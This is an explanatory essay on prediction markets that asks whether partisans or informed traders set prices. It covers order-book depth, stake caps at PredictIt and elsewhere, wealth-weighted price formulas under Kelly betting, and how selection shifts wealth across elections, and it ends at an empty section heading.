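# Who sets the price in small and large prediction markets: partisans or informed traders

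## How a prediction market sets a price, and what makes one thin

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, such as an election, a court ruling or next month's inflation figure. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and it trades until the result comes in. Newspapers and researchers read its price as a probability, so they take a price of 53 cents to mean a 53% chance. The University of Iowa ran an early prediction market, on a campus computer network, for the 1988 US presidential election. By April 2026, monthly trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, had reached nearly $24 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026).

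Anyone may trade, including a candidate's supporters. A supporter may buy out of hope, while someone with a better reading of the polls buys because the price is too low. Both orders push the price up. A common view is that supporters set the price in small markets with low betting limits, while large stakes attract informed traders who correct it.

### The contract and the order book

Every contract has a trader on each side. In an example from Tsang and Yang's *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (2026), one trader will pay 70 cents for Yes and another will pay 30 cents for No. Polymarket's software locks up the combined dollar, issues one Yes contract and one No contract, and pays the dollar to the holder of the winning contract. Because each trader pays the most they can lose upfront, the exchange bears no risk, as Sethi notes in *Prediction Markets* (2023). Either trader can leave early by selling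 their contract.

On 1 September 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* showed a 53% chance that Democrats would take the Senate; a winning $100 bet would have returned about $190. A trader who put the chance at 60% expected a 53-cent contract to pay 60 cents on average, and one who put it at 45% expected a No contract costing about 47 cents to pay 55, so both had a reason to trade. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, which makes it something like an average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. The price is a sound probability only if contracts priced at 53 cents win 53% of the time.

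Fees raise the break-even probability slightly above the price. Kalshi charges 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars on a contract with price p (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025, *Makers and Takers*). At a price of 50 cents the fee is 1.75 cents, so a buyer has to win almost 52% of the time to break even. The prices of rival outcomes should also add up to $1, but sometimes they don't. In April 2016, Sethi (2016) found that PredictIt's prices for which party would win the presidency added up to $1.08. Fees make it hard for traders to profit from correcting such an excess.

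Traders post offers in an order book, a public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce Kalshi's book of 7 May 2025 for a contract on whether US inflation for April would exceed 0.3%. Yes cost 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth was on offer at that price. The next $3,336 worth cost 33 cents, so a $500 order would have raised the asking price by one cent. The highest bid for Yes was 28 cents, which was also the last price traded. The implied probability was therefore 28%, 30% or 32%, depending on whether one used the last trade, the midpoint or the asking price.

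Here is the same $500 in two invented books.

| Asking price for Yes | Thin book: contracts on offer (cost) | Deep book: contracts on offer (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 cents | 200 ($104) | 20,000 ($10,400) |
| 54 cents | 200 ($108) | 20,000 ($10,800) |
| 57 cents | 200 ($114) | 20,000 ($11,400) |
| 60 cents | 200 ($120) | 20,000 ($12,000) |
| 64 cents | 500 ($320) | 50,000 ($32,000) |

In the thin book, the buyer takes all the contracts in the first four rows for $446 and spends the rest of the money at 64 cents. The price rises from 52 to 64 cents, and the buyer holds 884 contracts at an average of 56.5 cents. In the deep book, the buyer gets 961 contracts at 52 cents, and more than 19,000 remain on offer at that price. The books differ in depth, which is the amount of money needed to move the price by a given number of cents. Raising the asking price from 52 to 57 cents costs $212 in the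 thin book and $21,200 in the deep one.

The price may not stay at 64 cents. If other traders still think the event has an even chance, they can sell at the new price, and a few hundred dollars from them may bring it back down. Depth measures how much money it takes to move a price, not whether other traders will move it back.

### Four things people mean by "thin"

Strictly, a thin market is one in which a small sum moves the price a long way. People also call a market thin when little money changes hands, when few people trade, or when a stake cap (a limit on how much one trader may invest) keeps every position small. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

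Venues advertise their trading volume, but the figure depends heavily on how it is counted. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) puts betting on the 2024 presidential election at more than $3.5 billion on Polymarket alone. Tsang and Yang used blockchain records to reconstruct trading in Polymarket's main election market, taking care not to count the same money twice. Their monthly figures for Trump, Harris and Biden add up to about $895 million by election night. The larger number covers more candidates, but those three drew the vast majority of the trading, so much of the gap is probably due to different counting methods.

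A market can also have low volume because its price is already right and nobody sees a profit in moving it, as the political scientist Andrew Hall points out in *Building the truth machine* (2026). Hall prefers to estimate depth, measured as the cost of moving the price by 5 cents, and finds that only 1.3% of the political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket are expensive enough to move that news outlets should report their prices. These estimates are based on visible orders, and some traders keep automated orders off the book, so true depth may be greater.

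A market's depth can change greatly while its rules stay the same. Tsang and Yang regressed hourly changes in the log-odds of Trump's price, ln(p/(1 − p)), on the net dollars flowing into the contract, over rolling 30-day windows. The slope, known as Kyle's lambda, reached 0.518 per million dollars in the early months of 2024 and had fallen to about 0.01 by October. When the price is near 50 cents, a small change in log-odds changes the price, in dollars, by a quarter as much. A net purchase of $1 million would therefore have raised the price by about 13 cents in the thin period and by a quarter of a cent in October. The 13 cents is an extrapolation, since a million dollars was roughly a month's trading in that contract at the start of 2024. The slope also doesn't show whether buying moved the price or news moved both. These two problems probably don't explain a fiftyfold fall.

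The number of traders is a separate measure. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), with data to 10 August, reports fewer than 100 wallets in 80% of Polymarket's congressional markets. The top 1% of wallets made 68% of the volume, so high volume can come from very few traders. PredictIt has had the opposite problem, with many traders but little depth in its popular contracts. Until 2025 it admitted at most 5,000 traders to a contract, and its lawyers told the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that academics thought popular contracts filled up and then became illiquid.

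### The venues and their caps

Election betting is older than scientific polling. *Election Betting Markets* (2026) dates it to the 19th century, when New York brokers took bets on the curb outside the stock exchange. Caps on positions came with regulation. Iowa's market agreed to a $500 limit in return for a CFTC notice that the agency would take no action against it (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, 2006). The Iowa market was still running in autumn 2024, when Clinton and Huang compared it with Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket in *Prediction Markets?*. Intrade and its parent site Tradesports operated offshore, outside that agreement. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* describes Intrade in its last years as smaller and more informally run than Betfair, the British betting exchange.

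PredictIt opened in 2014 with a cap of $850 per trader in any one contract. In a letter of 14 July 2025, the CFTC dropped the 5,000-trader limit and tied the cap to the federal limit on what an individual may give a candidate per election. That limit was $3,500, and the Federal Election Commission adjusts it every two years, next in 2027. Breen reports in *Underdog Acquires Aristotle Exchange To Bring Prediction Markets In-House* that the $3,500 cap was still in force in March 2026. PredictIt's parent company had just sold a licensed exchange, but the sale did not include PredictIt, which still operates as an academic project.

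Kalshi has no legally binding limit on stakes, though in November 2026 it introduced a monthly deposit limit for traders aged 18 to 20 (Dawson, 2026, *Kalshi introduces new monthly deposit limit for young adult traders*). Elections are a small part of its business. Trading on the midterms had passed $1.4 billion by 3 November (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*), while trading on all subjects came to about $142 billion in the third quarter alone (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*).

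| Venue | Dates | Typical sums | Cap per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York curb betting | 19th century into the 20th | Agreed bet by bet | None |
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 1988; still trading in autumn 2024 | At most $500 a trader | $500 |
| Intrade (with Tradesports) | Early 2000s to 2013 | Over $15 million in 18 months on Bush's re-election in 2004 (Wolfers and Zitzewitz) | No US limit |
| Betfair | Since 2000 | A larger firm than Intrade | No fixed cap |
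| PredictIt | Since 2014 | Bounded by the cap | $850 per contract to July 2025; $3,500 since (CFTC) |
| Kalshi | Since 2021 | About $142 billion in all, third quarter of 2026 (Gouker) | None binding (2025); deposit limit for ages 18–20 (November 2026) |
| Polymarket | Since 2020 | Average trade $6.50, May–June 2026 (Pew Research Center) | None |

An uncapped market can still consist mostly of small bettors. The average Polymarket trader in Pew's sample spent a little over $600 in six weeks, but in October 2024 a handful of accounts on the same site put about $30 million on Trump.

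### Who is on the other side of the trade

Wolfers and Zitzewitz offer a compact way to sort traders. Each acts as if the chance of the event were

e = q + η + g + H × p(1 − p)/w,

where q is the objective probability, η the trader's error, and g the value of holding the position for its own sake. H is what the trader would lose outside the market if the event happened, p is the price and w the trader's wealth. The trader buys if e exceeds the price by more than the cost of trading, and sells if e falls short by more than that cost.

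An informed trader has a better estimate than the current price and trades to profit from the difference. A gambler has a large g. A hedger has a large H. In their example, someone who works in an industry that Bush's re-election would help sells the Bush contract as insurance, betting against the result he or she wants. A partisan trader bets on the outcome he or she prefers, either because hope has distorted the estimate (η) or because he or she enjoys owning the contract (g). The market maker posts buying and selling prices and earns the gap between them. That gap has to cover losses to better-informed traders, so it widens when there are many of them.

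Informed traders need uninformed ones to trade with. If everyone traded only for profit, and everyone knew this, any offer would suggest that the person making it had better information, and trading would stop. For this reason, Wolfers and Zitzewitz call the shortage of uninformed traders the main problem for most prediction markets. The current price is set by the orders of the marginal trader, so a market where nine traders in ten are partisans can still have an informed price if the tenth supplies the standing offers. In the same model, however, when no trader has inside information, higher trading costs drive out moderate traders and leave those with the largest errors or the strongest outside motives.

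### Keeping score

In August 2004, the contract on Bush winning the popular vote averaged 52 cents at Iowa, which had a $500 cap, and about 46 cents at the far larger Tradesports. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Because Bush won the popular vote, Iowa's score was (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Tradesports's was 0.29. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The small market did better here, but one event is very little evidence, since the same prices would have scored 0.27 and 0.21 if Bush had lost. A meaningful comparison needs averages over many events, and both markets must cover the same ones. Dan Schwarz, who has built forecasting markets and writes about them in Asterisk (2026), warns that questions differ in difficulty, which makes scores hard to compare across platforms.

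A market is calibrated if its prices match how often events happen, so that events priced at 10 cents happen one time in ten. On Kalshi, contracts priced below 10 cents pay out far less often than their prices imply. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of these contracts lost over 60% of their money, an example of the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are priced too high. A market can be calibrated and still be useless, for instance if it quotes 50 cents on each of a hundred contracts and fifty pay out. The Brier score detects this failure because it also measures how well prices separate the events that happen from those that don't.

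### The claim, in three parts

Robin Hanson, an economist and early champion of prediction markets, expresses a common hope about them in *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*: "The more trading's involved, the more accurate they tend to be." Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* raises a common suspicion, that irrational traders may have kept Trump's price up after he had lost the 2020 election. Some in the business think caps do harm, but PredictIt (2025) defended its new cap as a way to stop billionaires from distorting the odds.

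The claim is that partisans set the price when stakes are capped at small amounts, but that when traders can stake large sums, informed traders bring enough money to set a more accurate price. This claim depends on three propositions, each of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One condition is that, as stakes grow, a larger share of the money behind the price comes from people whose estimates are more accurate than the price. Trading records showing that the biggest accounts lose money, or back one side at any price, would be evidence against this.

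Another claim is that caps keep informed traders from correcting small markets. If so, prices for the same event on the same day should be less accurate where the cap is low. PredictIt's fourfold cap increase in July 2025 offers only a partial test, because the 5,000-trader limit was removed at the same time. Any improvement in accuracy afterwards could not be credited to the higher cap alone, but a lack of improvement would count against the claim.

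Finally, informed traders who have the money and permission to correct a biased price must also choose to do it. A price that stayed wrong for weeks in a deep, uncapped market would be evidence that they don't. For instance, the prices of rival outcomes might keep adding up to well over $1 after fees, even though anyone could profit from the gap. A single wrong forecast isn't such evidence, because events with a 30% chance do happen.

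## How traders' wealth weights the price

A trader with $1,000 who thinks a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying out would maximise expected profit by staking everything, but would have a 40% chance of losing it all. Anyone who keeps betting like this eventually goes broke. Economists therefore often assume that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes halving it as bad as doubling it is good. This trader would then stake $200. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion, and over a long enough series of bets it makes a trader with sound probabilities richer than any other rule would. If everyone in a market follows it, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

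### From one trader's order to the price

Let w be a trader's wealth, q the trader's own probability for the event, and p the price. After buying x contracts, the trader has w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it doesn't. The trader chooses x to maximise

q ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xp).

At the best x, a small change in the order makes no difference, which means that

q(1 − p)/(w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p/(w − xp).

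Solving for x gives the size of the order:

x = w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

A negative x means buying No. The order is proportional to both the trader's wealth and their disagreement with the price, so a trader with 500 times as much money as another who holds the same belief buys 500 times as many contracts.

Each Yes contract needs a matching No, so at the clearing price all the orders add up to zero. The term p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − p) = 0, or

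p = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked this out independently.

In a hypothetical market, 900 partisans have $100 each and believe their candidate has a 65% chance of winning, while ten informed traders have $50,000 each and correctly put the chance at 50%. The partisans have $90,000 in total and the informed traders have $500,000. The price is (90,000 × 0.65 + 500,000 × 0.50)/590,000, or 52.3 cents. The simple average of the 910 beliefs is 64.8%.

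He and Treich (2012), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, write the price as the simple average belief plus a second term, the covariance of belief and wealth divided by average wealth. In the example, the second term is −12.5 points because wealthier traders think the event less likely. If wealth and belief were uncorrelated, this term would be zero and the price would equal the simple average, however rich some traders were. Large stakes improve the price only if better-informed traders hold more of the money.

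It would be hard to tell from this market's trading volume who set the price. Each partisan buys about 51 contracts for $26.64, and each informed trader takes the other side of about 4,586 contracts for $2,188. The two camps must hold equal numbers of contracts, and they spend similar sums, about $24,000 and $22,000. The informed traders dominate because they have another $478,000, which they would use to sell more contracts if the price rose. An $850 limit on each trader's position, like PredictIt's old one, would rule out the informed traders' $2,188 positions and leave the price higher.

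The price is still 2.3 cents too high, which is the partisans' 15.3% share of the wealth multiplied by their 15-point error. Informed traders who bet this way never push the price to 50 cents, because at 50 cents they would have no reason to hold a position. They would need $1.26 million, 14 times what the partisans have, to bring the price within one cent of 50.

In the formula, w is the sum a trader uses to scale bets, which may be less than the trader's total wealth. For a professional, it may be the whole trading fund. A hobbyist with a house and a pension may count only the $100 in the account. If the ten informed traders also treated the market as a hobby and set aside $1,000 each, the price would be 63.5 cents, even though their total wealth and information would be unchanged.

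### Other attitudes to risk

The formula depends on the logarithm. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit and have a fixed budget. Each trader puts the whole budget into Yes if the price is even slightly below their belief, and into No if it is even slightly above. The market then clears where the price equals the share of the money held by traders whose beliefs are above it. At a Yes price of 33 cents, for example, a dollar buys twice as many Yes contracts as No contracts, so the market balances when one third of the money backs Yes.

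A price formed this way gives only a rough idea of traders' average belief. Manski proved that when the price is p, the average could lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². A price of 50 cents is compatible with any average from 25% to 75%, and a price of 10 cents with any from 1% to 19%.

In the example, though, traders of this kind would set the price at exactly 50 cents. The partisans would spend all $90,000 on 180,000 contracts, and the informed traders could take the other side with $90,000 of their $500,000. If the informed traders had only $1,000 each, the price would be 65 cents, because their $10,000 would run out long before the partisans' money did. With only two camps, one camp can set the price at its own belief and leave the other with no influence. This is close to what people usually mean when they say that the marginal trader sets the price. Under logarithmic betting, no single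 marginal trader sets the price, because every dollar of traders' wealth has a small effect on it.

Real traders probably fall somewhere between reckless and very cautious. Economists measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for traders with logarithmic utility. Gjerstad showed that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, a coefficient between ½ and 1 puts the price between the average belief and 50 cents, as with Manski's traders. His numerical results suggest the same for coefficients between 0 and ½. He also showed that a coefficient above 1 puts the price further from 50 cents than the average belief is. A price pulled towards 50 cents makes long shots too expensive, so incautious betting could explain part of the favourite-longshot bias without anyone misjudging a probability.

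If traders have equal wealth, logarithmic utility is the only attitude to risk that makes the price equal their average belief whatever those beliefs are, as He and Treich proved. With other attitudes to risk, the gap between the price and the average belief is usually small. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated prices for traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, and for most attitudes to risk the price was within about one point of the average. The gap widened when beliefs were further apart and when the event was very likely or very unlikely.

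They also used real data to estimate traders' average belief about Bush's chances of re-election in 2004. On the eve of the election, the contract on his winning cost 55 cents on Tradesports, while polls found that 62% of the public thought him the likelier winner. If traders' beliefs resembled the public's, these two figures limit what the average belief could have been. Under 21 combinations of assumptions about risk and the spread of beliefs, the estimates ranged from 54.2% to 58.6%, and the highest all came from Manski's assumption. So for an election near even odds, attitudes to risk probably matter less than how money is distributed among traders.

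The table shows the 900-and-ten example under different assumptions. The fourth row assumes betting only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends, as gamblers often do.

| Wealth of each informed trader | How traders bet | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Everyone logarithmic | 52.3 cents |
| $50,000 | Everyone more cautious (coefficient 3) | 52.3 cents |
| $50,000 | Everyone cares only about expected profit | 50.0 cents |
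| $50,000 | Logarithmic, but the informed stake a quarter of the usual sum | 56.3 cents |
| $1,000 | Everyone logarithmic | 63.5 cents |
| $1,000 | Everyone cares only about expected profit | 65.0 cents |

When all traders become more cautious together, the price barely moves, but when only the informed traders do, the error almost triples. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves the general rule behind the fourth row, that a trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount has the same influence as a full Kelly bettor with λ times the wealth. It also shows that staking a quarter of the Kelly amount is equivalent to moving one's belief three quarters of the way to the market price and then betting the full Kelly amount. Informed traders who adjust their beliefs toward the market price therefore lose influence to partisans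 who don't.

Traders seem to defer to prices. *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which traders revised their beliefs towards the price they saw, not towards the truth. Their attitudes to risk had no significant effect on prices. The revision of beliefs doesn't fit a model in which beliefs are fixed. If partisans and informed traders defer equally, the formula still gives the same price, but if one group defers more, its money has less influence on the price.

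Willingness to trade against a price can affect its accuracy even when everyone starts with the same wealth. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, studied an 18-month forecasting contest in which each trader began with 1,000 points. Some traders reliably pushed the price back toward where they had last left it whenever it drifted. Their orders made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, while large orders from the other traders made prices worse. The contest used an automated market maker that was always ready to trade, so the results don't show what such traders could do with $1,000 each in an ordinary order book.

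Early in this debate, the economics blog Marginal Revolution called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), because nobody needs the price to equal the average belief as long as it predicts well. The example supports this, since the price of 52.3 cents is a far better forecast than the average belief of 64.8%. But this defense of the price depends on the wealthiest traders being accurate, which the formula assumes. In a model by Siemroth, traders choose how much information to acquire, and in a numerical example the forecast bias was on average 10 percentage points smaller than in a model like Manski's. That makes it plausible that larger stakes lead to better-informed traders, though the size of the effect depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

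### When the money leans one way

Critics of election markets often point out that traders are mostly young men and don't resemble the electorate. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, built a model of when this would bias a price. In their model, too, the price is a weighted average of beliefs, and a trader's weight is the money he or she commits per point of disagreement with the price.

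Each voter has a political type, and the average type in the electorate is μ. Some kinds of voter are likelier to trade, or trade larger sums. The selection gap, Δ, is the average type in the market, counted by dollars, minus the average type in the electorate. Traders may also take themselves as typical. One of type v sees the average voter as μ + ρ(v − μ), plus random error. If ρ is 0, traders see the electorate as it is, and if it is 1, they assume that everyone is like them. The error in the price is then roughly

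Q′ × ρ × Δ,

where Q′ is how steeply the chance of winning rises with a candidate's perceived support.

Suppose half the voters are Republicans but Republicans hold 60% of the money in the market, so Δ is 0.10. With ρ at 0.02, Republicans think that 51% of voters are on their side, and Democrats think the same of theirs. In a close race, one extra point of support might raise a candidate's chance of winning by 10 points. If so, Republicans give their candidate a 60% chance, Democrats give the same candidate 40%, and the price is 52 cents, which is 2 cents too high. The error would disappear if the money were evenly split, because the two sides' biases would cancel, or if traders judged the electorate correctly.

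Setting either factor to zero therefore removes the bias only if supporters of both parties misjudge the electorate to the same degree. Suppose the money is evenly split and Democrats judge the race accurately, while Republicans overrate their candidate's chances by 20 points. The selection gap is zero, but the price is still 10 cents too high.

An unbiased price can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to party. The formula measures the error against the belief of someone who sees the average voter correctly. If that person and everyone else rely on bad polls, the price will be wrong by the same amount at any level of ρ or Δ.

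Crane and Strumpf add that the price in a large market can vary very little and still centre on the wrong probability. If the ten informed traders' estimates vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the price varies around 52.3 cents with a standard deviation of about 1.3 cents. With ten times as many traders in both groups, or 9,000 partisans and 100 informed traders, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 cents, but the price still centres on 52.3 cents. Adding traders averages out independent mistakes but doesn't correct a mistake shared by the traders who hold a fixed share of the money.

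A change in the mix of money as a market grows can help. Crane and Strumpf think this happened on Kalshi in 2024, where they found that the most active traders' positions didn't follow the politics of their neighbourhoods. A change in the mix could also hurt. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) analysed a market with one very rich, biased trader and found that the price moved in proportion to that trader's share of the money.

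### Winners gain weight

So far we have treated the distribution of wealth as arbitrary. Over many bets, wealth should shift toward people with better estimates, because they win money from people with worse ones.

Under logarithmic betting, a trader's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. In the example, if the partisans' candidate wins, their $90,000 grows to about $111,900. Their share of total wealth rises from 15.3% to 19.0%, and if everyone then bets on a similar event, the price will be 52.8 cents. If the candidate loses, their share falls to 11.2% and the next price is 51.7 cents.

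Beygelzimer and colleagues pointed out that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each trader's share of the wealth acts as the probability that the trader is right, and the share after each event equals the revised probability. This works even if no trader learns anything. In one simulation, 100 traders with fixed, random beliefs bet 150 times on an event with a 50% chance, and the price closely followed the frequency with which the event had occurred so far.

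They also proved that, over any series of events, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/s), where s is that trader's initial share of the wealth. Log loss is −ln of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the best trader starts with 1% of the money, the limit is 4.6. Over 1,000 events, that is a reassuring 0.005 per event. Over ten elections it is 0.46 per election, which makes the guarantee almost empty, since a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of only 0.69 per election.

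Even the best trader in a market may be inaccurate. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two traders betting repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 60%. One trader believed the probability was 30%, and the other believed it was 80%. When both bet the full Kelly amount, the optimist ended up with all the money, and the price settled at 80 cents. When they bet only one hundredth of that amount, both survived and the price averaged 60 cents. With these small bets, the pessimist's share of the wealth settled at about 40% and the optimist's at about 60%, so their errors cancelled out.

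This result suggests that a market is not always better off without its partisans. If one camp believes 65%, the other believes 35% and the truth is 50%, the price in a market with no informed traders could average 50 cents, provided everyone bets small fractions of their wealth. This would take many rounds, since each simulation ran for 100,000, and it works only if the truth lies between the two camps' beliefs. In the 900-and-ten example, the informed traders are already right, so the partisans only add error.

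Kets and colleagues summarise the main research on this kind of selection in ordinary financial markets. Blume and Easley, and Sandroni separately, showed that the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive if all traders save and invest optimally and are equally patient. De Long and colleagues found that traders with wrong beliefs can survive if they take more risk, because risky assets pay more on average. Traders in a prediction market don't earn this extra return for taking risk, because one trader's gain is another's loss.

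### Fifteen elections

How fast does selection work? If the true chance is 50%, a partisan who believes 65% gains on an informed trader by a factor of 0.65/0.50 = 1.3 when the event happens, and falls behind by a factor of 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 when it doesn't. One win and one loss together leave the partisan's relative wealth at 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of where it began. The average change in the logarithm is

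½ ln 1.3 + ½ ln 0.7 ≈ −0.047

per bet. Halving the partisan's relative wealth takes ln 2/0.047, or about 15 independent bets. The market price doesn't enter into this, since it affects both traders' wealth in the same way.

Even after 15 bets, there is still a 30% chance that the partisan has gained on the informed trader, because nine wins are enough. The calculation also assumes that partisans bet the full Kelly amount, more than a quarter of their wealth at a time. Those who bet less lose more slowly. So do those with smaller errors. Someone who puts the probability at 55% when it is 50% needs about 138 bets to lose half of their relative wealth.

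Fifteen bets on presidential elections would take 60 years. Ten elections have been held since the Iowa market opened in 1988, and a partisan who won five bets and lost five would have kept 62% of his or her original relative wealth. A partisan with a 5-point bias would take about 550 years to lose half of his or her weight in the price.

Betting on more contracts in the same election spreads a trader's risk much less than it seems to. Crane and Strumpf note that in 2024 the battleground states and Senate races largely repeated the national result, because the same swing in opinion affected them all. A partisan who bet on the same party in 20 races was therefore closer to making one large bet than 20 small ones.

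Wealth could shift to better forecasters faster in markets on weekly events, such as sports matches and economic figures. Someone who has made a fortune on inflation contracts then has more weight in the next election market. But skill at forecasting inflation may not carry over to politics, where the same person may have a favourite. In Bossaerts and colleagues' contest, which covered many subjects, the trader who most often showed the pattern they associate with good information showed it in 64 markets but not in 42 others.

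New money also works against selection. The proofs assume that the same traders keep betting and that nobody adds or withdraws funds. Kalshi opened its election markets on 4 October 2024, and traders bought $0.3 million of contracts that day and $114 million on election day. The last five days accounted for 63% of all purchases since the opening. Most of this money can't have been through a long series of election bets on the exchange, so the amount each trader had to bet depended on what they had earned elsewhere and how much they chose to deposit. Good forecasters may still have more money in the market if professional traders bring the largest sums, but that advantage would owe little to past accuracy in election markets.

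Crane and Strumpf suggest that a trader whose first position loses value may stop trading. This removes the trader's weight in the price at once, rather than gradually as their wealth shrinks. But after a single election, it removes traders who were unlucky as well as those who misjudged the odds. Supporters of the winning candidate stay on with more money, whether or not they had good reasons for their bets.

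Finally, partisans can replace their losses from their wages. In the 900-and-ten market, each partisan stakes $26.64 to win $24.31 on an even chance, for an average loss of $1.17 per election. If partisans bring their accounts back to $100 before each election, they keep their weight in the price, which stays close to 52.3 cents as long as the informed traders' wealth stays the same. The informed traders make an average profit of about $105 each per election, on $50,000, before fees.

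## What limits on bet size do to informed traders

A limit on bet size first affects the traders who want to bet the most. In the market with 900 partisans and ten informed traders, PredictIt's old $850 limit would not affect the partisans, who have at most $100 each, but it would cut each informed trader's stake from $2,188 to $850.

At a Yes price of p, a No contract costs 1 − p, so ten informed traders with $850 each can buy 8,500/(1 − p) of them. The partisans, who still follow the logarithmic rule, want 90,000(0.65 − p)/(p(1 − p)) Yes contracts. The two quantities are equal when

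90,000(0.65 − p) = 8,500p,

which gives p = 58,500/98,500, or 59.4 cents. Without the cap the price was 52.3 cents, and the true probability is still 50%.

At 59.4 cents, each informed trader would like to stake about $7,900, but the cap allows only $850. A logarithmic bettor with about $5,400 already wants the full $850 position, so wealth beyond that does not affect the price, and ten billionaires with the same estimate would produce the same price. The cap also prevents the informed traders from betting the $478,000 they held in reserve. If another 900 partisans arrived, the price would rise to 62.1 cents, compared with 54.0 cents in the uncapped market.

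### Headcount in place of wealth

More informed traders can make up for smaller stakes. The ten uncapped traders had $21,880 at risk in total. It takes about 26 traders to stake that much at $850 each, which returns the price to about 52 cents. Each would need to have roughly $20,000, far less than the original $50,000. With 30 informed traders who have $50,000 each, the price is 50.8 cents and none of them wants to stake more than $850, so the cap makes no difference.

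| Traders in the market | Price with no cap | Price with an $850 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 900 partisans, 10 informed | 52.3 cents | 59.4 cents |
| 1,800 partisans, 10 informed | 54.0 cents | 62.1 cents |
| 900 partisans, 26 informed | 51.0 cents | 52.2 cents |
| 900 partisans, 30 informed | 50.8 cents | 50.8 cents |
| 900 partisans, 10 informed, one partisan with $5 million | 63.7 cents | 59.7 cents |

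A market that caps bets can still be accurate if enough informed people trade in it, and it may not need many. Hall notes in *Building the truth machine* that Wolfers and Zitzewitz documented accurate forecasts from markets with only 20 to 60 participants. But markets that small may not have had a crowd of partisans for informed traders to outweigh.

Sethi thinks a slanted price attracts additional informed traders. In a comment on the blog post *How good are election prediction markets?*, he argued that a market dominated by people with one slant will draw in traders with the opposite slant. The newcomers needn't be well informed. If bets are capped, however, many people must notice the error and open accounts to correct the price, where one person with a large account might otherwise have been enough.

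David Rothschild, who also studies prediction markets, had doubts about this in the same post, written in November 2022 after markets had leaned towards a Republican wave that didn't happen. He observed that the political right dominated PredictIt's comment section, though he acknowledged that commenters are only a portion of traders. Because PredictIt limited each person's stake, he wrote, the price in some markets looked "a little closer to the average trader than the marginal trader", since a very confident trader couldn't correct it. The cap has a similar effect in the 900-and-ten market, where it moves the price from 52.3 cents to 59.4, more than halfway to the average belief of 64.8%.

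Crane and Strumpf likewise argue that a cap on bet size keeps each side's share of the money in a market close to its share of the people. They see support in PredictIt's 2016 records, where traders' positions followed their party registration more closely than Crane and Strumpf found on Kalshi in 2024.

PredictIt's old limit of 5,000 traders per contract could also keep informed traders out. Suppose 4,990 partisans, with $100 each and the same 65% belief, held all but ten of the places. Ten informed traders at the $850 cap would lower the price only to 63.9 cents. Returning it to 52.3 cents would take about 143 of them, so 133 would have to wait for others to leave. Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, suggest that inexperienced traders may have crowded out experienced ones, although they had no data on who held the places. A trader shut out of one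 candidate's contract could sometimes make much the same bet through a rival's.

### The case for a cap

The last row of the table shows a case where a cap helps. One partisan with $5 million, betting by the same rule as the others, would push the uncapped price to 63.7 cents. The ten informed traders have too little money, $500,000 between them, to keep it lower. Under an $850 cap, that partisan adds only 0.3 cents to the price. A cap therefore helps or harms depending on whether the largest accounts belong to partisans or informed traders.

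David Mason of Aristotle, the company behind PredictIt, defends the cap in the Technology Policy Institute interview *John Phillips and David Mason of Aristotle Discuss Political Prediction Markets*. He says that regulators worry about manipulation, but that it is hard to imagine with an $850 limit, given how much money there is in elections. Stershic and Gujral add that small positions reduce the need to police manipulation and insider trading, and that the cost of policing a larger market might lead to higher fees.

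This defence applies when one trader or a few try to move the price, but not when 900 people who share a mistaken belief each stake about $14 on it, as the partisans in the example do at 59.4 cents.

### What correcting a price was worth

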